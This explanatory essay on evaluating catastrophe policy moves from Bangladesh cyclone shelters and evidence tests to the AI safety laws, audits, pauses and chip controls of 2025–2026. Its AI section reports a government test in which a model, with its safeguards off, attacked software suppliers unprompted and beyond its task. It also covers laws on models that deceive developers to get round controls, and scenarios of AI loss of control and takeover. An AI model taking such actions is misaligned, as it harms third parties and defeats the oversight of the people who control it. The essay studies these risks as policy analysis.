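A shelter may save nobody if people are not warned to use it. The village of Char Khali had a shelter at its centre in 2007, but no volunteer came to warn the villagers and few of them owned a radio. Nobody used the shelter, and 74 of the 1,043 residents died.

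### What else differed between the storms

A rough model helps to show how much of the fall in deaths evacuation could explain:

> deaths = people in the path of the surge × share who do not evacuate × death rate among them

Between 1991 and 2007, the share of people who stayed at home fell from 69.5% to 67%, or to 59% by Alam's figure. That change alone would have reduced deaths by 4% or 16%, but deaths fell by at least 94%. Most of the difference must come from the other two factors, meaning that fewer people were in the path of the surge or that those who stayed at home were more likely to survive.

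The surge was probably smaller in 2007. *The Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991* (Chowdhury, 1993) describes surges of up to 30 feet (9 metres), whereas Paul reports up to 20 feet (6 metres) for Sidr. Sidr also came ashore beside the Sundarbans, a vast mangrove forest where few people live. One village is weak evidence, but in Char Khali, where nobody reached the shelter, 7% died, a third of the rate Bern and colleagues found among people without a solid refuge in 1991.

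An analyst comparing the storms should measure the water, because most victims drown. Comparing wind speeds would have given the opposite result, because Sidr had the fastest winds of the three. Sources also disagree about the storms' ratings on the usual five-point hurricane scale. Alam puts all three in category 4, while *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people* puts the 1970 storm in category 3 and the 1991 storm in category 5.

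Bangladesh also became richer. UNISDR gives some of the credit to better education, health and sanitation and to falling poverty. Wealth can save lives directly by paying for stronger houses. Of the 362 older heads of household whom Alam's team interviewed, 17% lived in single-storey brick or part-brick houses, up from 3% in the past. But wealth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* describes an investigation that found that several countries, including Cuba and Vietnam, had surprisingly few deaths for their level of risk and income. Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis killed more than 140,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar. Forecasters had given several days' warning, but the authorities did little to pass it on.

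Bangladesh's policies may still have worked. Evacuation rose from under 1% in 1970 to 30.5% in 1991, which by the same model would have cut deaths by about 30%. Embankments and mangroves may also have reduced the surge that reached people's homes in 2007, an effect that evacuation rates don't measure. Haque and colleagues concede that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, but say these measures "appear to have saved millions of lives". That seems too high. To save even two million people, the measures would have had to prevent four disasters as deadly as the 1970 storm, and only two comparable storms had struck since.

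The lesson applies only partly to global catastrophes. Bangladeshis can learn from one cyclone before the next, the surge recedes within hours, and the rest of the country can send help. A global catastrophe may offer none of these advantages. Checking each link still applies. In Bangladesh, it showed that evacuation was a weak link, which could not have been seen from the death toll alone.

### Contribution analysis

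John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed *contribution analysis* around 2001 for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. The analyst sets out the theory of change, collects the existing evidence for each link, and considers what else could explain the result. The analyst then writes a "contribution story", looks for its weakest points and gathers more evidence there. Analysts usually conclude that the programme was one of several causes, and they may not estimate how much it contributed.

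Mayne's later work gives four conditions for a credible claim. In the case of Bangladesh:

- *The theory is plausible.* People drown in surges, and raised buildings keep them out of the water.
- *People carried out the plan.* They did so only partly. Of 3,976 shelters built by the mid-1990s, river erosion or neglect had put 1,576 out of use.
- *The expected steps happened.* Most people heard the warnings in 2007, but most stayed at home.
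- *The analyst has accounted for other influences.* The smaller surge, the place of landfall and rising wealth probably all mattered.

This supports the claim that warnings and shelters saved many lives in both 1991 and 2007, but not the claim that they caused most of the fall in deaths between those two storms. Contribution analysis relies heavily on judgement, so an evaluator who works for the programme may accept a weak link that an outsider would question.

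### Four tests of evidence

*Process tracing* tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for traces that the cause should have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four such tests in 1997. They differ in how likely the evidence is to turn up if the claim is true and how likely it is to turn up if the claim is false. The table uses invented probabilities to show how each test changes the confidence of someone who starts at 50%.

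| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Haque and colleagues note that households with radios had lower death rates in cyclones than those without. This is weak evidence that hearing a warning saves lives, because people who can afford a radio can often afford a stronger house too.

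A hoop test can rule out a claim but can't prove it. If better warnings cut deaths between 1991 and 2007 by persuading many more people to leave, evacuation must have risen a lot. It rose by 2.5 percentage points by Paul's figures and by 11 points by Alam's. Both increases are far too small to explain a fall of more than 90% in deaths, so the claim fails.

Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence does little to weaken the claim. In 1991, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, some people swam to the roofs of community centres as the water reached roof level. It is hard to see how they would have survived without the buildings. Even if nobody had reported this, the buildings might still have saved everyone who walked in earlier.

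Doubly decisive evidence would settle whether a causal link holds, but it is rare. The closest example for the link between nearby shelters and survival is a comparison of two islands hit by a cyclone in 1985. According to *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (1986), the families studied on Urir Char, which had no shelters, lost 40% of their members, while those on Sandwip, which had at least eight, lost 3.4%. Very little except the shelters could explain such a gap if the same surge hit both islands, but the comparison is much weaker if Urir Char was lower or took a deeper surge.

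Hoop tests are probably the most useful of the four for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because a policy can fail one in advance. If a government can't get respirators to water workers in the first days of a drill, that part of its pandemic plan doesn't work.

### Smaller events and near misses

Between 2013 and 2017, four category 1 cyclones struck Bangladesh and killed between 6 and 45 people each. Storms like these show whether volunteers turn up and whether people trust the warnings, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen in the worst case. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* found that fewer than 2% of cyclones killed more than 1,000 people, and that two storms, Gorky and Nargis, caused over two thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. No category 4 cyclone has hit Bangladesh since Sidr, so its newer shelters are untested in a storm that severe.

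Failure in a small event is more informative than success, because a shelter that runs out of room in a weak storm will almost certainly do so in a strong one, while a shelter that has enough room in a weak storm may still run out in a strong one.

A *near miss* is an event in which some defences fail but another defence, or luck, prevents a disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The incident showed that a faulty sensor could lead to nuclear war, and that an early step in that sequence, the false alarm, had already happened.

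An alarm that could have started a war doesn't show how close the war was. Ten such alarms in a decade would mean a risk of about 10% if each had a 1% chance of starting a war, but only about 1% if each had a 0.1% chance. A policy that halved the number of alarms would halve the risk, provided the remaining ones were no more dangerous. But a fall in reported alarms might only mean that officers had become more secretive.

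People also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. Participants who knew about earlier near misses tended to take more risk.

### Exercises and component tests

An exercise can test links between a policy and its intended effect that no real event has tested. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that started in China. During the exercise, officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Neither problem had been fixed when COVID-19 arrived within months and exposed both again.

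A good result from an exercise is harder to interpret, because the organisers choose the scenario and the participants know that nobody will die. A more realistic test can make people doubt later warnings. Two months before Sidr, Bangladesh kept a tsunami warning in force after Indonesia had withdrawn its own, and more than a million people left the coast in what was in effect an unplanned drill for a mass evacuation. No tsunami came, and nearly 19% of the people who stayed at home during Sidr told Paul they hadn't believed the new warning because of the false alarm.

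Component tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. In Barguna district in 2007, many megaphones went unused because volunteers had no working batteries, a problem that someone could have found by spending an afternoon checking the equipment. Haque and colleagues report that only two in five shelters were usable in 1991 because of flooding, which someone might have predicted from a survey of ground levels.

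Such tests can't show that the parts will work together. In a cyclone, the same wind and water can drown out the megaphones, block the roads and flood the shelters.

### Expert judgement and numerical models

When analysts cannot get a number from past events or tests, they often ask experts to estimate it. In a structured *expert elicitation*, they define each quantity precisely, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and collect the answers separately before any discussion. Some also score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. To evaluate a policy, it is better to ask about each link in the causal chain, with and without the policy, than to ask for the policy's total effect. An expert on vaccine factories, for example, may know how quickly they could increase production but have no special insight into whether an attack will happen.

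Elicitation can show what experts believe and where they disagree, but not whether they are right. This is a particular problem for catastrophes, because experts almost never learn how accurate their estimates were. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on such risks put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 1%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. People who disagree about the size of a risk can often agree more easily on a policy's relative effect than on its absolute effect. If both groups thought a policy would halve the risk of extinction, it would remove 3 percentage points by the experts' estimate and half a point by the superforecasters'.

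A numerical risk model combines numbers from all these sources. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods*, for example, uses hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity to map cyclone risk along the Bangladeshi coast. Event trees do something similar for a sequence of steps. A model is most useful for estimating what would happen if one number changed. Suppose shelters stood within a mile of every home, so that 52% of people evacuated instead of 33%. Under the rough model above, deaths would fall by 28%.

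That figure assumes the extra people would find room, which the formula doesn't account for. Paul's survey shows that many would not have. Someone has to compare the model with what people actually did to find this omission, because more computing power or more decimal places wouldn't reveal it. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there is no record of what people did.

### RAND's assessment of six threats

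The assessment that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required looks 30 years ahead. For RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed published research on the six threats that the act names. They could attach useful probabilities to only some of them:

| Threat | Likelihood they could give | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
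| Asteroids and comets | A 300-metre object about every 100,000 years, and a 3-kilometre one about every 10 million | Comparatively little, thanks to geological records and telescopes |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Where and when the next one will happen, and its effects worldwide |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Tipping points, and temperatures in later decades |
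| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Human decisions, and indirect effects such as famine |
| Pandemics | No figure in the summary, but strong evidence that natural ones will increase | Laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | None ("deeply uncertain") | Both likelihood and consequences, with little data or rigorous modelling |

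The firmest figures are for natural hazards that have left a physical record. A supereruption has about a 0.2% chance in the 30 years that the act covers, and the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid has about a 0.0003% chance. Willis and colleagues expect those two risks to stay level or fall over the next decade. They expect the other four to rise because of human activity, though they have little confidence in how much the AI risk will rise. The evidence is weakest for several of the risks they expect to grow.

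Even when a hazard's probability is reliable, there may be nothing to do about it. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. They can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they list several options for addressing it, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm. Their summary doesn't estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk from any of the six threats. They recommend more federal research, and detailed plans where the evidence is good enough.

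*To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the act a blueprint for how governments can assess such risks. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security published the assessment in late October 2024. The act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians and an exercise to test it. Neither appears to have become public by the end of 2026, although officials may have done some of the work in private.

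If the act has lowered the risk of a catastrophe, some agency must now have a plan, a budget or a stockpile that it would not otherwise have had. Congress could apply this simple hoop test by asking each agency to name such a plan, budget or stockpile.

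## Which risks do the AI policies of 2025 and 2026 reduce?

Willis and colleagues could not put a number on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and there is no record of past ones to check a policy against. Even so, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, the EU has begun to apply its own rules, and developers have sometimes restricted or paused their work. Nobody can yet count the catastrophes these policies have prevented, but we can ask which step toward a catastrophe each one changes.

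### Fitting the terms to AI

With AI, the hazard is a capable system combined with either a person who misuses it or a harmful tendency of its own. For example, a model that helps engineers find and repair software flaws becomes a hazard when a thief uses it to exploit them. Exposure is what the system can reach, including the people who can use it, the networks it connects to and the actions its operators permit. Vulnerability is weakness in whatever the system reaches, such as unpatched software, suppliers that fill DNA orders without screening them, or a hospital that can no longer work without the system.

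The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, provides more exact terms for describing exposure. A system's *deployment context* is where it is used and for what purpose. Its *affordances* are the means by which it can affect the world, such as an email account. Its *permissions* are what its operators authorise it to do with those affordances. For example, a system might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there. Operators can limit all three without knowing exactly what the system's capabilities and tendencies are, which researchers still struggle to measure.

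These terms fit AI less well than they fit storms, because an AI system can search for weak points in the defences and a storm can't. Suppose a computer network has ten entrances, each with an independent 1% chance of being unlocked. An intruder that tries one at random gets in 1% of the time, but one that tries all ten gets in nearly 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An AI system that keeps trying different ways to finish a task is more like the second intruder, so the average strength of the defences is a poor guide to the risk.

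A capable system might also increase its own exposure. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Software that finds security flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so the same ability can be part of the hazard and also reduce vulnerability.

### Six risks and where policy can act

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six commonly discussed risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws one example pathway for each:

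| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where Chin would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A model with relevant abilities | Someone releases a weapon's agent | Mass injury and death | The model's abilities, and pandemic defences |
| Cyberattack | A model with offensive abilities | An attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains | The model, cyber defences and limiting the damage |
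| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent system | It makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Mostly before such a system exists |
| Gradual loss of control | Systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy | Mostly in how society uses AI and supports people |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | More use of carbon-intensive power | Environmental damage | Efficiency, clean energy and carbon removal |
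| Geopolitical conflict | A destabilised world | Almost any trigger | War | Relations between states |

Chin treats a model's abilities as the hazard, as most developers' own safety tests do, even though those abilities can also do good. People will resist removing a useful hazard, so measures later on the pathway matter more. Chin concludes that acting early, where developers have the most control, is necessary but not enough.

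The paper also sorts the risks by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one system or many cause it, and whether the harm falls on outsiders. For example, checking customers may help against intended misuse, and investigating what went wrong may help against accidents. One measure may therefore work on several pathways that share a feature.

The six pathways are examples, and Chin assigns no probabilities to them. They also differ in quality. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and the "hazard" in the geopolitical pathway would be a risk factor by Dafoe's definition.

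### Loss of control and the "state of vulnerability"

Most of the laws discussed below mention loss of control, but people disagree about what it means. Stix and colleagues reviewed the definitions and found that the EU's code of practice includes cases where people can regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, describes having no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and may be very hard to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

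They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly advanced system has, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control, which misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger. They expect society to reach this state because companies and governments gain so much from giving capable systems more to do. They argue that most pathways from there eventually lead to loss of control.

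This last claim depends on how the chance of a trigger changes over time, as well as on the number of pathways. If the chance stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one trigger in a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total chance would never exceed about 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so their model shows why safeguards would have to last but doesn't establish that they would fail.

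The term "state of vulnerability" is also broader than "vulnerability" as disaster researchers use it. It includes the AI system's own abilities and permissions, so it covers hazard and exposure too. A policy that keeps an AI system out of a power station's controls would help to prevent such a state by reducing exposure rather than vulnerability in the narrower sense.

### From a serious accident to a permanent catastrophe

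According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the result of a harmful AI incident would be permanent only if its effects spread, attempts to intervene failed, and people could not preserve or rebuild what they lost. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI system can break into a company is not evidence that the damage would spread worldwide.

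They separate three outcomes, namely extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of people's influence over the future. The third might happen without any dramatic disaster, as institutions hand over one decision after another and lose the means to take them back. In simplified notation, their account of the total risk is

> P = p × (1 − Q) + r

where *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens, and *r* is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe.

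The first part resembles the product of defence layers in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' paper. The second can change which policy looks best. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, but as an invented example, suppose *p* is 2%, *Q* is 95% and *r* is 0.3%. The total is then 0.1% + 0.3%, or 0.4%. A policy that halved the chance of a sudden catastrophe would lower the total only to 0.35%, because most of the risk in this example comes from the gradual route.

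### Adapting to AI that already exists

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from AI development to harm into five stages: someone develops a system, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Policies on the first two stages change which AI abilities exist or who gets them. *Adaptation* means acting on the last three stages, taking the spread of AI as given.

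"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes three kinds of adaptation. In the case of a cyberattack on a water company, *avoidance* makes the attempt less likely, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps by using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. *Remedy* limits the damage after a successful attack, through spare pumps and plans for quick repair.

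Their main argument for adaptation is that abilities spread as they become cheaper. By one estimate they cite, the computing to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls would then have to cover many small developers instead of a few large ones, and eventually perhaps individuals. Adaptation also avoids some of the drawbacks of restrictions, which keep useful knowledge from medical students as well as from attackers.

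But adaptation works poorly where society can't defend itself in time. In Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control, almost nothing can be done once the system exists. Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions. They make no claim about how well any particular measure would work.

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner connected the two approaches with the idea of an *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first system with a dangerous ability and the point when many people have such a system. Restrictions on the leading developers can lengthen that period, but they lower the risk mainly if defenders use it. If defenders repaired 10% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, about 53% would be left after six months and 28% after a year. If they repaired nothing, a longer delay would only postpone the attacks.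 The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab is one attempt to use such a delay.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, including publishing a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk.

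New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The state opened a registration portal in November, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

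A published framework or an incident report lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. A company might improve its safeguards because outsiders will read about them, or an official might warn other developers about a failure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, defends SB 53 partly as a source of evidence for later policies. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Ziosi and her co-authors concede that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the 13 has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, which supported the law, and another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

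The weakest part of these laws is probably their definition of an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York statute, which covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody doesn't count, so the definition leaves out many near misses. California's statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

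Both states also set a low threshold for catastrophe. Bot Mutiny describes it as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. That is reasonable for a state government, but 10% of humanity is about 16 million times as many people. A company could comply fully by preparing only for the smaller disasters. New York also exempts the incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether officials responded.

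Some critics think California conceded too much to industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, and a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Industry groups complain instead about the burden on companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning by Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This objection is weaker against laws whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million.

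Congress may still override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors released a revised outline that would allow stronger state laws to remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January.

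### The EU's rules and code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act lets the European Commission fine companies that break them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses *systemic risk*. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

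Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Chin notes that the code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It mainly addresses the hazard, because developers who follow it must look for dangerous abilities and tendencies and reduce them. It goes further than SB 53 as originally passed, since developers must manage the risks as well as publish their plans for doing so.

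The code's weakest part is how developers decide that a risk is acceptable. They set most of the criteria themselves, and the Commission's staff must judge whether those criteria are good enough. If a developer sets its limit too high, it can follow its own procedure and still release a dangerous model. Supporters answer that a regulator can't write fixed technical limits for systems that change every few months. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

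An amending law postponed some of the Act's other duties, those on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. The delay should have little effect on the pathways in Chin's table, since most of them involve general-purpose models.

### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the California and New York laws but adds independent audits of safety compliance. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require any developer to be audited. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest that could affect their judgement.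 The governor ordered officials to speed up some of the deadlines, which originally ran to 2029.

An audit can lower risk by getting a company to keep its safety promises more often, so its effect depends on how much those promises reduce risk when kept. Suppose a company's main safeguard stops half of all potential accidents, but staff skip it 20% of the time. Without an audit, 60% of the accidents still happen. If an audit cuts the skipping to 5%, 52.5% happen, a reduction of one eighth. A safeguard that stopped 80% of accidents would lower the figure to 36% even if staff still skipped it 20% of the time, but an auditor who checks only compliance would not ask for a better safeguard.

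Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that companies can't be left to grade their own homework. But according to Mondaq, one of the California laws may reduce a company's legal liability if it has had an audit. A superficial audit could therefore give a company some of that protection without making it safer.

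The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for outside auditors. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its effect depends on what a company does after a bad audit. It may still help if an auditor finds a problem that managers missed and would want to fix.

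A state report published in November 2026 and summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that California go further by setting minimum standards and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. Its proposals would also let officials order the emergency shutdown of a model and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The legislature hasn't adopted these recommendations. Sienicki and Sienicki give several reasons why an off switch may not be enough, including that systems can run in many places, people can depend on them, and the danger can be hard to notice in time.

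### Compute thresholds and chip controls

A compute threshold determines which developers must follow another rule and has no effect on its own. Legislators like it because developers can estimate before training how much computation they will use. It also spares small companies the cost of rules meant for the largest ones.

The assumption most likely to fail is that dangerous abilities require that much computation. Suppose an ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today, and the amount needed halves each year. After two years it takes 10²⁶, and from then on a developer can produce it without crossing the American threshold. Bernardi and colleagues' figures on GPT-3 suggest that such falls can be fast. Lawmakers can lower the threshold in response, but the law would then cover more and more developers of harmless models.

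Export controls on advanced chips bind the companies that make and sell them. The controls are meant to limit how much computation other countries, especially China, can use for AI. They act on the hazard by delaying capable systems or making them scarcer. They do not directly affect how safely American companies use the chips they have.

Smuggling and substitution can weaken the controls. A buyer may get chips through a company in a third country, rent computers abroad, use less powerful chips more efficiently or develop its own chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. As of 1 December, members of both parties were pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

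Defenders of chip export controls say that delaying China gives the United States time to make its own systems safer and keeps powerful military tools from a rival. Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build an independent chip industry. The controls could also make cooperation on safety harder, which matters for Chin's geopolitical pathway. If they lower the chance of a dangerous Chinese system but raise the chance of a war over AI, nobody can tell whether they reduce the total risk without estimating both effects.

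### Restricted access to cyber abilities

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the plan.

The restriction on Astra reduces exposure by keeping its most dangerous abilities from most people who might misuse them. It can also reduce vulnerability if the testers use those abilities to find and repair flaws in important software. The restriction binds OpenAI's customers and, through them, anyone who would have used Astra to attack somebody.

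Other developers may soon offer the same abilities with fewer restrictions, and a thief could copy the model. Limits on customers also do little about a system that causes harm when no user intends it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2% of runs it completed an attack on software suppliers that was outside its task and that nobody had asked for. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The test doesn't show how the protected version behaves, but it does show that the safeguards need to stop harmful actions the model takes unprompted, as well as malicious requests.

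Supporters of openness object that restrictions also keep useful tools from small organisations with weak defences. OpenAI says it plans to widen access. Who gets it first matters, because a hospital network may gain more from early access than another security company would.

### Pauses in training

Pauses act directly on the hazard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

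A pause reduces risk very little if nothing changes before work resumes. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of operation, pausing it for two weeks removes about 0.04 percentage points of risk. If the company uses those two weeks to halve that chance, risk falls by half a percentage point in every later year. The value of a pause therefore depends mainly on what the developer must finish before it ends.

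These pauses bind only the company that announces them, and a competitor may use the time to catch up. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy dropped a pledge to stop development without adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor and Transformer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for coordinated limits on the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. California's proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement would partly solve the problem of competition, but only among developers the state can regulate.

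### Mandatory insurance

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can make accidents rarer as well as pay for the damage afterwards. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse those that ignore its safety rules.

The argument for requiring insurance is strongest when an accident could cost more than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safety measure costing $40 million a year would halve that chance and save society an average of $500 million a year. But the company can lose only what it owns, so the measure would reduce its expected loss by just $5 million a year, far less than the measure costs. If the law requires $100 billion of insurance and the insurer charges a fair price for the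 risk, the premium is $100 million a year. The safety measure would halve the premium, saving the company $50 million a year, which is more than the measure costs.

This works only if the insurer can tell which developers have adopted the measure. If every developer pays the same premium, adopting the measure saves nothing on insurance, and being insured may make a developer less careful. Trout calls the balance between these effects the *net regulatory effect*. The article describes cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, and others in which they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

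To favour the cases where insurers regulate well, Trout proposes a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes. It would encourage the major developers to share one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that they own together, and bar a developer from setting up its own private insurer. Critics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often regulate well, and insurers have almost no data for pricing a novel catastrophe. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund the research. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to buy insurance.

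### The policies compared

| Policy | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Step it changes | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act starts in January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | Hazard and response, if someone acts on the information | The definition leaves out many near misses |
| EU rules and code | Duties since August 2025; code voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Hazard, through assessment and safeguards | Developers largely choose what risk is acceptable |
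| Audits | SB 315 starts in January 2027; White House accord voluntary | Large developers in Illinois; the accord's signatories | Whether developers keep their safety promises | The promises may be weak |
| Compute thresholds and chip controls | Thresholds in force; Congress considering stricter controls | Large developers; chip sellers | Hazard, by deciding who has duties or who gets chips | Better efficiency, smuggling and substitution |
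| Restricted cyber access | OpenAI's policy since September 2026 | OpenAI's customers | Exposure, and vulnerability if defenders use the time | Other developers reach the same ability |
| Pauses in training | Announced in August and September 2026; voluntary | The company that pauses | Hazard | Work may resume without better safeguards |
| Mandatory insurance | Proposal | Major developers | Hazard, through pressure on developers to take more care | Insurers can't price the risk well |

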